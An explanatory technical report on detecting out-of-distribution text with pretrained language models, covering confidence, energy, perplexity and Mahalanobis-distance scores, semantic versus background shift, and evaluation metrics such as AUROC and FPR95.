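# Detecting Out-of-Distribution Text with Pretrained Language Models: Contrastive, Generative and Bayesian Methods

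## What it means to detect out-of-distribution text

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ in kind from the data used to train or adapt a machine-learning model. A system that recognises such an input can decline to answer, or refer the input to a person or another model. For example, a sentiment classifier might sort film reviews into positive and negative. If a user types "What is the capital of Mongolia?", the classifier must still divide a probability of 1 between those two labels, even though the question expresses no opinion about a film. It can easily assign 0.97 to "positive", and someone who saw only that output could not tell the question from a rave review.

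Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, measured how often this happens. They built a film-review classifier on RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, and gave it questions from TREC-10, a dataset of questions grouped by answer type. At a confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of genuine reviews, the classifier also accepted 61.3% of the questions.

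Models are much larger now, but Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, argue that even very large ones are still limited by their training data and can be confidently wrong on rare or unfamiliar inputs. The problem also arises outside classification. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, give the example of a model that learned to summarise news articles and then receives a cooking recipe.

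### Models, embeddings and probabilities

Most detectors start from a pretrained transformer, a neural network that represents each token (a word or part of a word) by mixing in information from the tokens around it. Developers train it in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns from a vast body of unlabelled text, typically by filling in missing words or predicting the next one. During fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller dataset for one task, such as labelled reviews.

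Transformers come in three designs. Encoder-only models such as BERT and RoBERTa turn a text into vectors (lists of numbers), which suits classification. Decoder-only models such as the GPT series generate text one token at a time. Encoder-decoder models such as T5 read an input with one half of the network and generate an output with the other, as in translation or summarisation. All three represent each token as a vector; the base version of BERT has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per token in each. The embedding of a whole text is a single vector, usually the average of its token vectors or the vector of a special token added to the text. Several detectors measure how far a new text's embedding lies from those of familiar texts.

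A classifier's last layer computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ for an input $x$ into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Because the exponential grows fast, a logit modestly larger than the others gets a much larger probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, and it assigned its top digit an average probability of 91%.

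A model that generates text gives a different kind of probability, one for the text itself. It multiplies the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The product shrinks as a text gets longer, so a long ordinary sentence can look less probable than a short strange one. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, found the raw product highly sensitive to length for this reason, and used perplexity, which averages over the $T$ tokens:

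$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

### In-distribution means the task data

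A pretrained model has two sets of training data, and "in-distribution" (ID) refers to the smaller one, which is used to adapt or calibrate the model for its task. The geography question is therefore OOD for the film-review classifier, even though RoBERTa's pretraining data very probably included thousands of sentences about capitals.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, illustrate the point with MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems. When asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, MetaMath divided 30 states by 50 to get 60%, multiplied back and gave 30 as the answer. The subject was almost certainly not new to Llama 2, but the question was unlike the mathematics problems in the fine-tuning data, and MetaMath treated it as a mathematics problem anyway.

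Researchers also disagree about which departures from the task data should count as OOD. Hofmann and colleagues define an input as OOD when its probability density under the ID distribution is below some small value, which would include a very eccentric film review. Zhou and colleagues count an input as OOD only if its true label is outside the classifier's set of labels. By this definition, long amateur film reviews are not OOD for a classifier trained on short professional ones. But Arora and colleagues use this same pairing to test OOD detection, because the reviews differ in style and length.

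### A score and a threshold

Whatever the definition of OOD, a detector has a scoring function $s(x)$ and a threshold $\gamma$. The scoring function assigns each input a number, and in this report a higher number always means the input is more likely to be OOD. The detector flags the input if $s(x) > \gamma$ and accepts it otherwise. Practitioners commonly set $\gamma$ by scoring ID texts held back from training and choosing the value that 95% of them fall below. This requires no OOD examples, which matters because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything a system was not built for.

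The simplest score for a classifier uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of its top class:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the softmax probability as a baseline, and it is still used as one. It detects noise better than the 91% figure suggests, because in their experiment a random noise image received a lower probability than a random real digit about 90% of the time. The softmax probability was therefore useful for ranking inputs, even though it was badly misleading as a measure of confidence.

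MSP does throw information away, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Take a two-class model that gives one input the logits 9 and 4 and another the logits 3 and −2. The gap is 5 in both cases, so the top probability is 0.993 in both cases. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall size of the logits:

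$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, a constant that smooths the logits, not the token count from the perplexity formula. With $T = 1$ the two inputs have energies of about −9.01 and −3.01, and the second now looks much more suspicious. The logarithm of the MSP score, the top softmax probability, equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so the two terms partly cancel in MSP, which makes familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to tell apart.

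Liu and colleagues tested a classifier of small photographs, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images. Switching from MSP to energy cut the average share of OOD images accepted from 51.0% to 33.0%. This gain has not carried over reliably to text. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, energy reduced the share of OOD texts accepted from 30.5% to 15.8% for a classifier of newsgroup posts, but raised it slightly for the film-review classifier, from 61.3% to 63.2%. Energy can only help if the size of the logits differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and training a classifier to separate positive from negative reviews does not ensure that difference.

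### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

The literature uses "unsupervised" in two senses, so detectors described this way can have had very different data to work with. Zhou and colleagues mean that training includes no OOD examples, though their classifier still learns from labelled ID texts. Hofmann and colleagues (2026) use the word the same way. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, also discard the task labels and use only unlabelled ID texts. Zhang and colleagues work without labels too, and explain in a footnote that "supervised" in their paper refers to whether ID data is labelled, not whether OOD data is present.

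MSP and energy both need a classifier trained on labelled texts, but perplexity and some distances between embeddings do not. A summariser has no classes, so only the label-free methods can be used to guard it. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) offers a clearer scheme that groups methods by the data they use: OOD examples, labelled ID texts without OOD examples, or unlabelled ID texts alone.

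### Measuring a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. Suppose three reviews (ID) score 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, and two questions (OOD) score 0.10 and 0.40. The question scores higher in five of the six review–question pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Many papers report AUROC multiplied by 100.

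AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use, while FPR95 uses only the threshold at which the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. The name comes from treating ID as the "positive" class, which makes an accepted OOD input a false positive. The 61.3% in the film-review example is an FPR95.

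Neither number reflects how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector has an FPR95 of 12%, which is respectable.

| | Inputs | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 9,900 | 9,405 | 495 |
| Out-of-distribution | 100 | 12 | 88 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,417 | 583 |

The detector raises 583 flags, of which 88, or about 15%, are correct. If half of the inputs were OOD, about 95% of its flags would be correct at the same threshold. A better score would not help much, because the threshold is set to reject one ID input in twenty. Even with an FPR95 of zero, only 100 of 595 flags, or 17%, would be correct. The operator would have to raise the threshold, and FPR95 does not measure how many OOD inputs the detector would then miss. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 that AUROC is a poor guide when one class greatly outnumbers the other, and also reported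 the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flags that are correct. That area depends on the mix of ID and OOD inputs in the test, so it applies to a deployed system only if the system receives a similar mix.

The name FAR95, for "false alarm rate", can also mislead, because papers define it in two opposite ways. Zhou and colleagues use it as a synonym for FPR95. Arora and colleagues, and Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, use it for the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. The two quantities can differ widely for similar detectors. Both Hendrycks and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the large version of RoBERTa on the same film reviews, scored inputs by MSP and tested on RTE, a set of sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence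 follows from the other. Hendrycks and colleagues report an AUROC of 90 and a FAR95 of 36%, while Zhou and colleagues report 89.2 and 59.7%. Differences between training runs may explain part of the gap in FAR95, but the opposite definitions probably explain most of it. The FAR95 figures from Arora and Hendrycks are therefore not directly comparable with FPR95 figures from elsewhere. Setting the threshold under their definition also requires OOD examples, which a deployed system would not have.

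### The first comparison of pretrained transformers

Four datasets recur throughout this research:

- SST-2 contains short excerpts from professional film reviews, labelled positive or negative.
- IMDB contains 50,000 full-length film reviews by amateurs, with the same two labels.
- 20 Newsgroups contains about 20,000 posts from online discussion groups on 20 subjects, among them motorcycles, space and computer hardware.
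- CLINC150 contains 22,500 short requests to a digital assistant, covering 150 intents such as transferring money, and 1,200 requests that match none of them.

In 2020 Hendrycks and colleagues used the first of these to test whether pretrained transformers detect OOD text better than the older models they were replacing. They trained a range of classifiers on SST-2 and scored inputs by MSP. The older models included a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, and LSTM and ConvNet neural networks that start from pretrained word vectors (word2vec or GloVe). The OOD inputs came from five sources: 20 Newsgroups, image captions, English sentences from a translation dataset, and two collections of sentence pairs. The results below are averages over the five sources, in percent. FAR95 is used in the reversed sense, as the share of ID inputs falsely flagged when 95% of OOD inputs are detected.

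| Classifier | Mean FAR95 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 88.4 | 54.2 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 92.2 | 49.3 |
| ConvNet with GloVe | 63.1 | 72.5 |
| DistilBERT (a compressed BERT) | 42.5 | 83.1 |
| BERT Base | 33.0 | 88.1 |
| BERT Large | 30.5 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | 43.0 | 88.7 |

Several of the older classifiers did no better than guessing, and some did worse. The bag-of-words model had an AUROC of 17 on 20 Newsgroups, which means it usually gave posts about motorcycles and hardware a higher top probability than film reviews. The pretrained models did much better, although none cleanly separated the reviews from the OOD text. RoBERTa had the best AUROC but more false alarms than either full-sized BERT model, mainly because of the image captions and the translation sentences. There, it had to reject more than 60% of the reviews to catch 95% of the OOD text.

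Why pretraining helped so much was less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that the diversity of the pretraining text and the training objective each played a part, but they did not settle the question. They rejected the explanation that the transformers were simply more accurate classifiers. The quantity of text does not explain the improvement either, since the GloVe vectors were trained on roughly 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion.

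Arora and colleagues pointed out a weakness in this test a year later. All five sources were plainly not film reviews, and people generally know what a system is for, so inputs meant for an entirely different task should be uncommon. The same argument applies to the geography question, but it applies less well to an assistant that takes requests in ordinary language, because its users cannot know exactly which requests it supports. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) built CLINC150 for that situation in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. Its unsupported requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing", resemble the supported ones in style and often in topic. A BERT classifier with a threshold on its top probability identified the right intent for 96.2% of supported requests, but caught only 52.3% of the unsupported ones. Among systems trained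 with 250 examples of unsupported requests, the best caught 66%.

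## Semantic shift and background shift

The unsupported requests in CLINC150 express intents that are new to the classifier, though their style is familiar, whereas the long amateur reviews in IMDB have familiar labels and differ in style. Arora and colleagues focused their study on this difference and found that a score that works well on one kind of input often does badly on the other.

### Features that depend on the label and features that do not

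They assume that any representation $\phi(x)$ of a text divides into two independent parts, semantic features $\phi_s(x)$ and background features $\phi_b(x)$:

$$\phi(x) = [\phi_s(x);\ \phi_b(x)], \qquad p(x) = p(\phi_s(x))\,p(\phi_b(x))$$

The semantic features vary with the label $y$, and the background features do not:

$$p(\phi_s(x) \mid y) \neq p(\phi_s(x)), \qquad p(\phi_b(x) \mid y) = p(\phi_b(x))$$

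A semantic shift is a change in the distribution of $\phi_s$, and a background shift is a change in the distribution of $\phi_b$. In film reviews, "beautifully" is a semantic feature because it is more common in positive reviews, while "movie" is a background feature because it is about equally common in both classes. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift because it mostly replaces "movie" with "book" and keeps the words of praise. A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking assistant is a semantic shift because it belongs to no class in the training data.

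Whether a feature is semantic or background depends on the task. A text's topic, such as motorcycles or space, is background for a sentiment classifier but is the label for a 20 Newsgroups classifier. Arora and colleagues accept that the two shifts often occur together, and they classify each pair of datasets by the more prominent shift.

### Why confidence misses a background shift

A classifier's confidence is an estimate of $p(y \mid x)$. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the probability of the text given the label, times how common the label is:

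$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

Splitting the text into its two parts gives

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_b(x) \mid y)\,p(\phi_s(x) \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The background term has the same value for every label, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_s(x) \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The log density of the text is the sum of a semantic term and a background term, $\log p(x) = \log p(\phi_s(x)) + \log p(\phi_b(x))$, so a change in either term changes the total.

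For example, suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, and "beautifully" has a probability of 0.03 in positive reviews and 0.01 in negative ones. "Movie" has a probability of 0.2 in both, and "book" 0.002 in both. A text with "movie" and "beautifully" is positive with probability 0.006/(0.006 + 0.002), or 0.75. Replacing "movie" with "book" divides both terms by 100, so the probability is still 0.75, but the density falls from 0.004 to 0.00004.

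The derivation has two weak points. First, its second step requires the two kinds of feature to be independent within each class, but the stated assumption is only that they are independent overall. Ordinary language often breaks this condition. For example, "long" is praise for a battery's life but a complaint about a queue. Second, the formulas describe true probabilities, which a neural network only approximates, perhaps badly on texts unlike its training data. A real classifier's confidence may therefore respond to background features, and the derivation predicts only that it will tend not to.

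### The simulation

Arora and colleagues first checked the reasoning on artificial data whose true probabilities they could compute. Each point has 200 coordinates and belongs to one of two equally likely classes. The semantic coordinates average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, the background coordinates average 0 in both, and every coordinate has a variance of 1. The best possible classifier uses only the sum of the semantic coordinates.

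Adding a constant to every background coordinate produced a background shift. The classifier's confidence never detected the shift better than chance, while the density estimate became a better detector as the shift grew.

For the semantic shift they used 40 semantic and 160 background coordinates, and varied how many semantic features the ID and OOD points shared. (The paper describes a larger overlap as a stronger shift, but it is a weaker one.) Both scores were at chance with full overlap and nearly perfect with none. With partial overlap, the confidence score generally did better.

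A rough calculation shows why the classifier has the advantage. Suppose half of the 40 semantic features move to coordinates that used to be background. For these OOD points, the classifier's sum averages 20 in size instead of 40, with a standard deviation of about 6.3, so ID and OOD points are about three standard deviations apart. The density depends on the squared distance from the nearest class centre across all 200 coordinates. This distance averages 200 for ID points, with a standard deviation of 20, and 240 for OOD points, so the gap is two standard deviations. The density also responds to the semantic change, but it includes noise from irrelevant coordinates that the classifier ignores.

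### Fourteen pairs of datasets

For real text, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned two models of similar size on each ID dataset. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, with 110 million parameters, as a classifier and used it to compute the MSP score. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a decoder-only model with 117 million parameters, to predict the ID texts and used it to compute perplexity.

Twelve pairs represent background shift. Six combine SST-2, IMDB and Yelp Polarity, a set of business reviews with the same two labels. The other six combine SNLI, MNLI and RTE, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. RTE merges two of the three labels in the other two datasets, so its pairs also involve a slight semantic shift. Two pairs represent semantic shift. One uses the five most frequent classes of a HuffPost news collection as ID and the other 36 as OOD, and the other splits 14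 classes of Wikipedia text from DBPedia into four and ten.

The table gives AUROC in percent. The oracle is a separate detector trained on examples of the OOD data. The last column is the classifier's accuracy on the OOD data minus its accuracy on the ID data, in percentage points.

| ID data | OOD data | Perplexity | MSP | Oracle | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9 | 66.2 | 100.0 | −1.8 |
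| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7 | 57.5 | 99.8 | +0.6 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 96.9 | 82.6 | 100.0 | −6.3 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 77.9 | 67.1 | 100.0 | −0.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9 | 85.9 | 99.8 | −9.3 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 86.6 | 61.8 | 100.0 | −5.0 |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6 | 78.7 | 99.8 | −22.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 96.7 | 75.6 | 99.7 | −12.2 |
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2 | 45.1 | 99.7 | +6.9 |
| RTE | MNLI | 81.4 | 55.5 | 97.0 | +2.2 |
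| MNLI | SNLI | 75.7 | 56.1 | 99.7 | −4.4 |
| MNLI | RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 | 96.7 | −8.3 |
| News Top-5 | Other news | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.0 | n/a |
| DBPedia Top-4 | Other DBPedia | 75.4 | 88.8 | 99.6 | n/a |

Perplexity won on eleven of the twelve background pairs, with an average of 87.9 against 67.4 for MSP. MSP won on both semantic pairs.

MSP was weakest where the classifier remained accurate on OOD text. The classifier trained on RTE was 6.9 points more accurate on SNLI than on RTE, and MSP fell below chance on that pair. The same pattern appeared in a test with five MNLI genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone conversations, each used in turn as ID and OOD. Over the 20 pairs, perplexity scored between 60.6 and 92.7, and MSP between 45.3 and 59.2. MSP's lowest score came from a classifier trained on articles from *Slate* magazine and tested on government text, where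 accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.8%. Confidence is supposed to track the chance of being right, so MSP was working as originally intended in these cases.

The evidence on semantic shift is thinner. It comes from only two pairs, and on one of them, DBPedia, the order reverses under FAR95, with perplexity raising fewer false alarms than MSP when catching 95% of the OOD texts. Two controlled experiments by Arora and colleagues support the general pattern. In the first, they appended unrelated passages of 25 to 200 words to film reviews, using Wikipedia for the ID set and online comments for the OOD set, and longer passages helped perplexity more. In the second, they moved news classes from ID to OOD ten at a time, and MSP improved. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) later found the same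 ordering on average over eight pairs, four of each kind.

The weakness on background shift also depends on the classifier. A larger RoBERTa, with 355 million parameters, closed much of the gap to perplexity in telling Yelp from IMDB, but hardly changed the result on news. Arora and colleagues speculate that the larger network represents some background features, which would depart from the idealised derivation.

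Perplexity, too, misses some shifts. Hofmann and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, a small language model, using its broad training corpus, the Pile, as the ID data. Perplexity detected tweets with an AUROC of 99.2 and clinical text with 85.9, but the AUROC was only 65.1 for posts from the forum 4chan and 48.3 for a collection of reports. A shift in domain does not always make text harder to predict, especially for a model trained on many domains.

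### How much the benchmarks demand

The oracle in the table is a logistic regression on a bag of words. Arora and colleagues trained it on 80% of the test texts, labelled by source, and tested it on the rest. It scored at least 96.7 on every background pair, so word choice alone separates these datasets almost completely. Length probably helps too, since Chen and colleagues report an average of 230 tokens for IMDB reviews and 19 for SST-2 excerpts. A high score on such a pair is weak evidence that a detector can recognise subtle differences.

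A deployed detector still has a harder task than the oracle, because it has no OOD examples to show which words are informative. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured this disadvantage for image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Restricting a distance-based detector to the features most useful for a given OOD dataset raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But features that helped on one dataset made detection worse on others, so an operator could not have chosen them in advance.

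On the news pair, however, the oracle scored only 72.0, less than MSP, so it is not a true upper limit. The 36 remaining news classes probably share little vocabulary that distinguishes them from the first five.

### Repetition and misleading cues

Arora and colleagues also tried eight challenge datasets, which other researchers had built to expose models' shortcuts. For the first, annotators had edited IMDB reviews as little as possible to reverse their sentiment. The other seven use MNLI as ID data and alter or replace its sentence pairs by rule.

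| Challenge set | Main shift | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited IMDB reviews | Semantic | 53.5 | 63.7 |
| HANS (templates with high word overlap) | Background | 98.3 | 55.0 |
| Added negation | Background | 44.5 | 60.5 |
| Phrase repeated five times | Background | 19.6 | 51.6 |
| Spelling errors | Background | 43.9 | 57.7 |
| Phrase added once | Background | 42.4 | 61.7 |
| Antonyms | Semantic | 4.5 | 55.3 |
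| Numerical reasoning | Semantic | 27.5 | 75.8 |

MSP did poorly on most sets because the classifier relied on spurious cues, features that correlate with a label in the training data but don't determine it. In MNLI, a second sentence that shares many words with the first often follows from it. "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" share every word, but neither implies the other. HANS consists of such cases, and a classifier that relies on word overlap gives them the wrong label with high confidence.

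Repetition lowered perplexity, whereas a detector needs unusual text to have higher perplexity. One set appends "and true is true" five times to the first sentence of each pair, and GPT-2 predicts repeated phrases very easily. If each word in a ten-word sentence has a probability of 1/32, the sentence's perplexity is 32. Adding 20 words with a typical probability of 1/2 lowers the perplexity of the whole to about 5, even though the text is now stranger to a reader. Altered pairs had a lower perplexity than ordinary ones about 80% of the time, and Arora and colleagues warn that an attacker could use repetition to get past a detector based on perplexity.

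An operator could also flag text with unusually low perplexity, which would catch many of the antonym examples. This tests whether a text is typical rather than whether it is probable. But Li and colleagues point out that different definitions of typicality lead to very different detectors, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

They also object in principle to using density as a criterion, and illustrate this with points on a line. ID points follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and OOD points one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the ID density flags points far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, flags points with high values and reaches 0.921. The best detector uses the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density, which even an exact ID density does not determine. Likelihood-ratio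 methods try to approximate this ratio.

### Whether to reject inputs the classifier can handle

The classifier trained on SST-2 correctly labelled 94.4% of Yelp's business reviews and 93.8% of film reviews. Perplexity could catch 95% of the business reviews while flagging only 5.2% of the film reviews. MSP scored 57.5, barely distinguishing the two. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) also reports classifiers that do better on Yelp than on the SST data they were trained on, and suggests that Yelp's longer reviews contain more cues and so produce more confident predictions. Whether perplexity or MSP did better depends on whether the classifier should reject the business reviews at all.

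Zhou and colleagues would accept business reviews because one of the classifier's labels is still correct for them, whereas any label it gave an input from an unknown class would be wrong. Chen and colleagues would reject business reviews in safety-critical settings. They argue that accuracy tends to fall significantly under a background shift, and that a conservative system should not risk misclassifying such inputs.

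Accuracy fell on nine of Arora's twelve background pairs, by as much as 22.6 points, and rose on the other three. Once the operator knows the accuracy, the high cost of mistakes alone cannot justify rejecting the Yelp reviews. Suppose that referring an input to a person has a fixed cost. With 5.6% of Yelp reviews mislabelled, referral is cheaper only if a mistake costs more than about 18 referrals. For film reviews, with an error rate of 6.2%, the threshold is about 16. A mistake costly enough to justify rejecting the Yelp reviews would therefore justify rejecting the film reviews too. For the SNLI classifier, the threshold is about 10 on its own data and 3 on RTE, so rejecting only the unfamiliar inputs makes sense when a mistake costs between about 3 and 10 referrals.

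The stronger reason for caution is that the operator usually does not know the accuracy. With labelled examples from a new source, the operator can measure accuracy, see whether the source resembles Yelp or RTE, and decide whether to reject its inputs. Without them, rejection is a reasonable precaution when mistakes have serious consequences, but wasteful when they don't.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose to settle the dispute by having a detector reject exactly those inputs that the deployed classifier gets wrong. The detector should then reject every input from an unknown class, as well as the 5.6% of business reviews and 6.2% of film reviews that the classifier mislabels. It should accept all background-shifted inputs only if the classifier labels every one correctly, and reject them all only if the classifier mislabels every one. The drawback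 is that the detector no longer detects unfamiliarity as such, and the same review may need to be rejected before the classifier is retrained and accepted afterwards.

Which detector looks best also depends on whether the goal is to find new classes or misclassified inputs. In Averly and Chao's experiments on images, MSP often beat newer methods at finding misclassified inputs, and *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports a similar result. A method can therefore improve at finding new classes without getting better at finding errors.

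Some inputs fit neither policy neatly. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes changes that keep the set of labels the same but make the task ill-posed. In text, an example would be a review cut off after three words, so that nobody can recover the reviewer's opinion. Accepting this input because its label belongs to the known set would be a mistake.

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the wider field, treats semantic shift as the mainstream target, with exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging. It also offers a broader definition, under which OOD inputs are those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize", so the people who deploy the model decide what counts as OOD.

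Their decision can affect some groups of users more than others. Arora and colleagues cite a toxic-comment classifier whose accuracy was 34.2% lower on the worst-served demographic group than on average. A detector that flags comments mentioning such a group could prompt more careful handling, but it could also be used to discriminate against the group.

### Other names for the two shifts

Papers on OOD detection use several other labels, which correspond only roughly to semantic and background shift.

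| Label | Usual meaning | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs change but the labels still apply | Background shift |
| Same-domain shift | New classes from the same collection | Semantic shift |
| Cross-task shift | Inputs from a dataset built for another task | Both shifts together |
| Near-OOD | Inputs that closely resemble the ID data | Often semantic shift |
| Far-OOD | Inputs that plainly differ from the ID data | Often both shifts together |

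The terms "near-OOD" and "far-OOD" describe how large a shift is, but not whether it is semantic or background. Many authors use "near-OOD" for new classes in a familiar domain, but the study of between-layer smoothness also applies it to background shifts. Its detector did better than all the others on the background shift but relatively poorly on the semantic one, and a single near-OOD average would have hidden this difference.

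Researchers disagree about how to treat cross-task pairs. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) label the pairing of 20 Newsgroups with SST-2 a semantic shift, since film sentiments are not newsgroup topics. Chen and colleagues classify such pairs as both semantic and background shift, because the style and subject change too. Arora and colleagues exclude them as unrealistic. Including these pairs can make detection look easier. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, MSP had an AUROC of 94.6 when a 20 Newsgroups classifier received texts from other tasks, but only 76.4 when the OOD texts came from a newsgroup held out of training. For question types in TREC-10, the AUROC fell from 98.1 to 73.7. Much of the success on cross-task pairs may therefore come from background differences, even when the pairs are labelled semantic shift.

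The same problem affects how detectors are judged. Li and colleagues trained BART, an encoder-decoder model, on MNLI and report that confidence-based scores accepted more than 95% of SNLI inputs as in-distribution at the usual threshold. They count this as a failure, but SNLI has the same three labels as MNLI, so those inputs are not OOD under the definition Zhou and colleagues use.

Spurious cues do not fit the division between semantic and background shift. In MNLI, word overlap counts as a semantic feature by the formal definition because it varies with the label, but it does not determine the label. HANS breaks the link between word overlap and the label, and Arora and colleagues classify it as mainly a background shift.

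## Distance from the training data in a pretrained model's embeddings

Distance-based scores measure how far a new text's embedding lies from the embeddings of ID texts. They assume that a pretrained model places similar texts close together. Unlike classifier confidence and perplexity, they don't use the model's output probabilities.

### Turning a text into one vector

A text's embedding is usually the average of its token vectors or the vector of a special token, which BERT and RoBERTa place at the start. In a decoder-only model, each token's vector depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the first token's vector carries no information about the rest of the text. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan et al., 2023) therefore uses the last token's vector.

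The choice between the first token's vector and the average of the token vectors sometimes makes little difference. Uppaal and colleagues compared the two in RoBERTa, with 20 Newsgroups as the ID data and seven other datasets as OOD, and got almost identical results. But when Xu and colleagues tried to separate film reviews from other text using BERT's tenth layer, the first token gave an AUROC of 87.7 and the average only 52.1.

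Averaging token embeddings can also remove the differences a detector needs to tell ID from OOD texts. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with texts of two tokens, each represented by two numbers. In every ID text, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In every OOD text, they lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). All the averages fall near (0, 0), so no score based on the average can separate the two groups, even though their tokens never overlap. For a news summariser, replacing the plain average with learned weighted averages reduced the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepted as ID from 39.7% to 4.7%, averaged over four OOD datasets.

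Detection performance also depends on where in the network the embeddings are taken. RoBERTa's classification head contains an extra layer before the logits, and Uppaal and colleagues got better results from the vectors that enter this layer than from those that leave it. For a newsgroup classifier tested on RTE, using the layer's output instead of its input raised FPR95 from 28.5% to 37.3%.

### Mahalanobis distance

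The simplest score is the Euclidean distance from the average ID vector. But ID vectors vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, and a deviation is stronger evidence of OOD text in a direction where they vary little. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by dividing the deviation in each direction by the spread of the ID data in that direction.

To compute it, a developer fits a Gaussian distribution to the embeddings $h(x)$ of the ID texts. If the texts have labels, each class $c$ with $N_c$ texts gets its own mean, and all classes share one covariance matrix, which records how much the $N$ vectors vary around their class means in each direction:

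$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(x_i)-\mu_{y_i}\big)\big(h(x_i)-\mu_{y_i}\big)^{\top}$$

The OOD score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_{c}\,\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

Without labels, the developer treats all the ID texts as one class with a single mean.

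Two of the papers print the score with a sign that contradicts how they use it. Zhou and colleagues define higher scores as more likely OOD but put a minus sign in front of the distance. Uppaal and colleagues accept an input when its score is above the threshold but leave the minus sign out. Code that follows either formula literally would accept the most distant texts and reject the closest. The errors are probably only in the printed formulas, because both papers report high AUROCs, and a reversed score would turn an AUROC of 98 into 2.

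Consider a two-dimensional example with the mean at (0, 0), a variance of 4 along the first axis, a variance of 0.25 along the second and no correlation between them. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

$$\frac{2^2}{4} + \frac{0^2}{0.25} = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0^2}{4} + \frac{2^2}{0.25} = 16$$

The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is unremarkable. The second is four standard deviations away, so a detector would very likely flag it.

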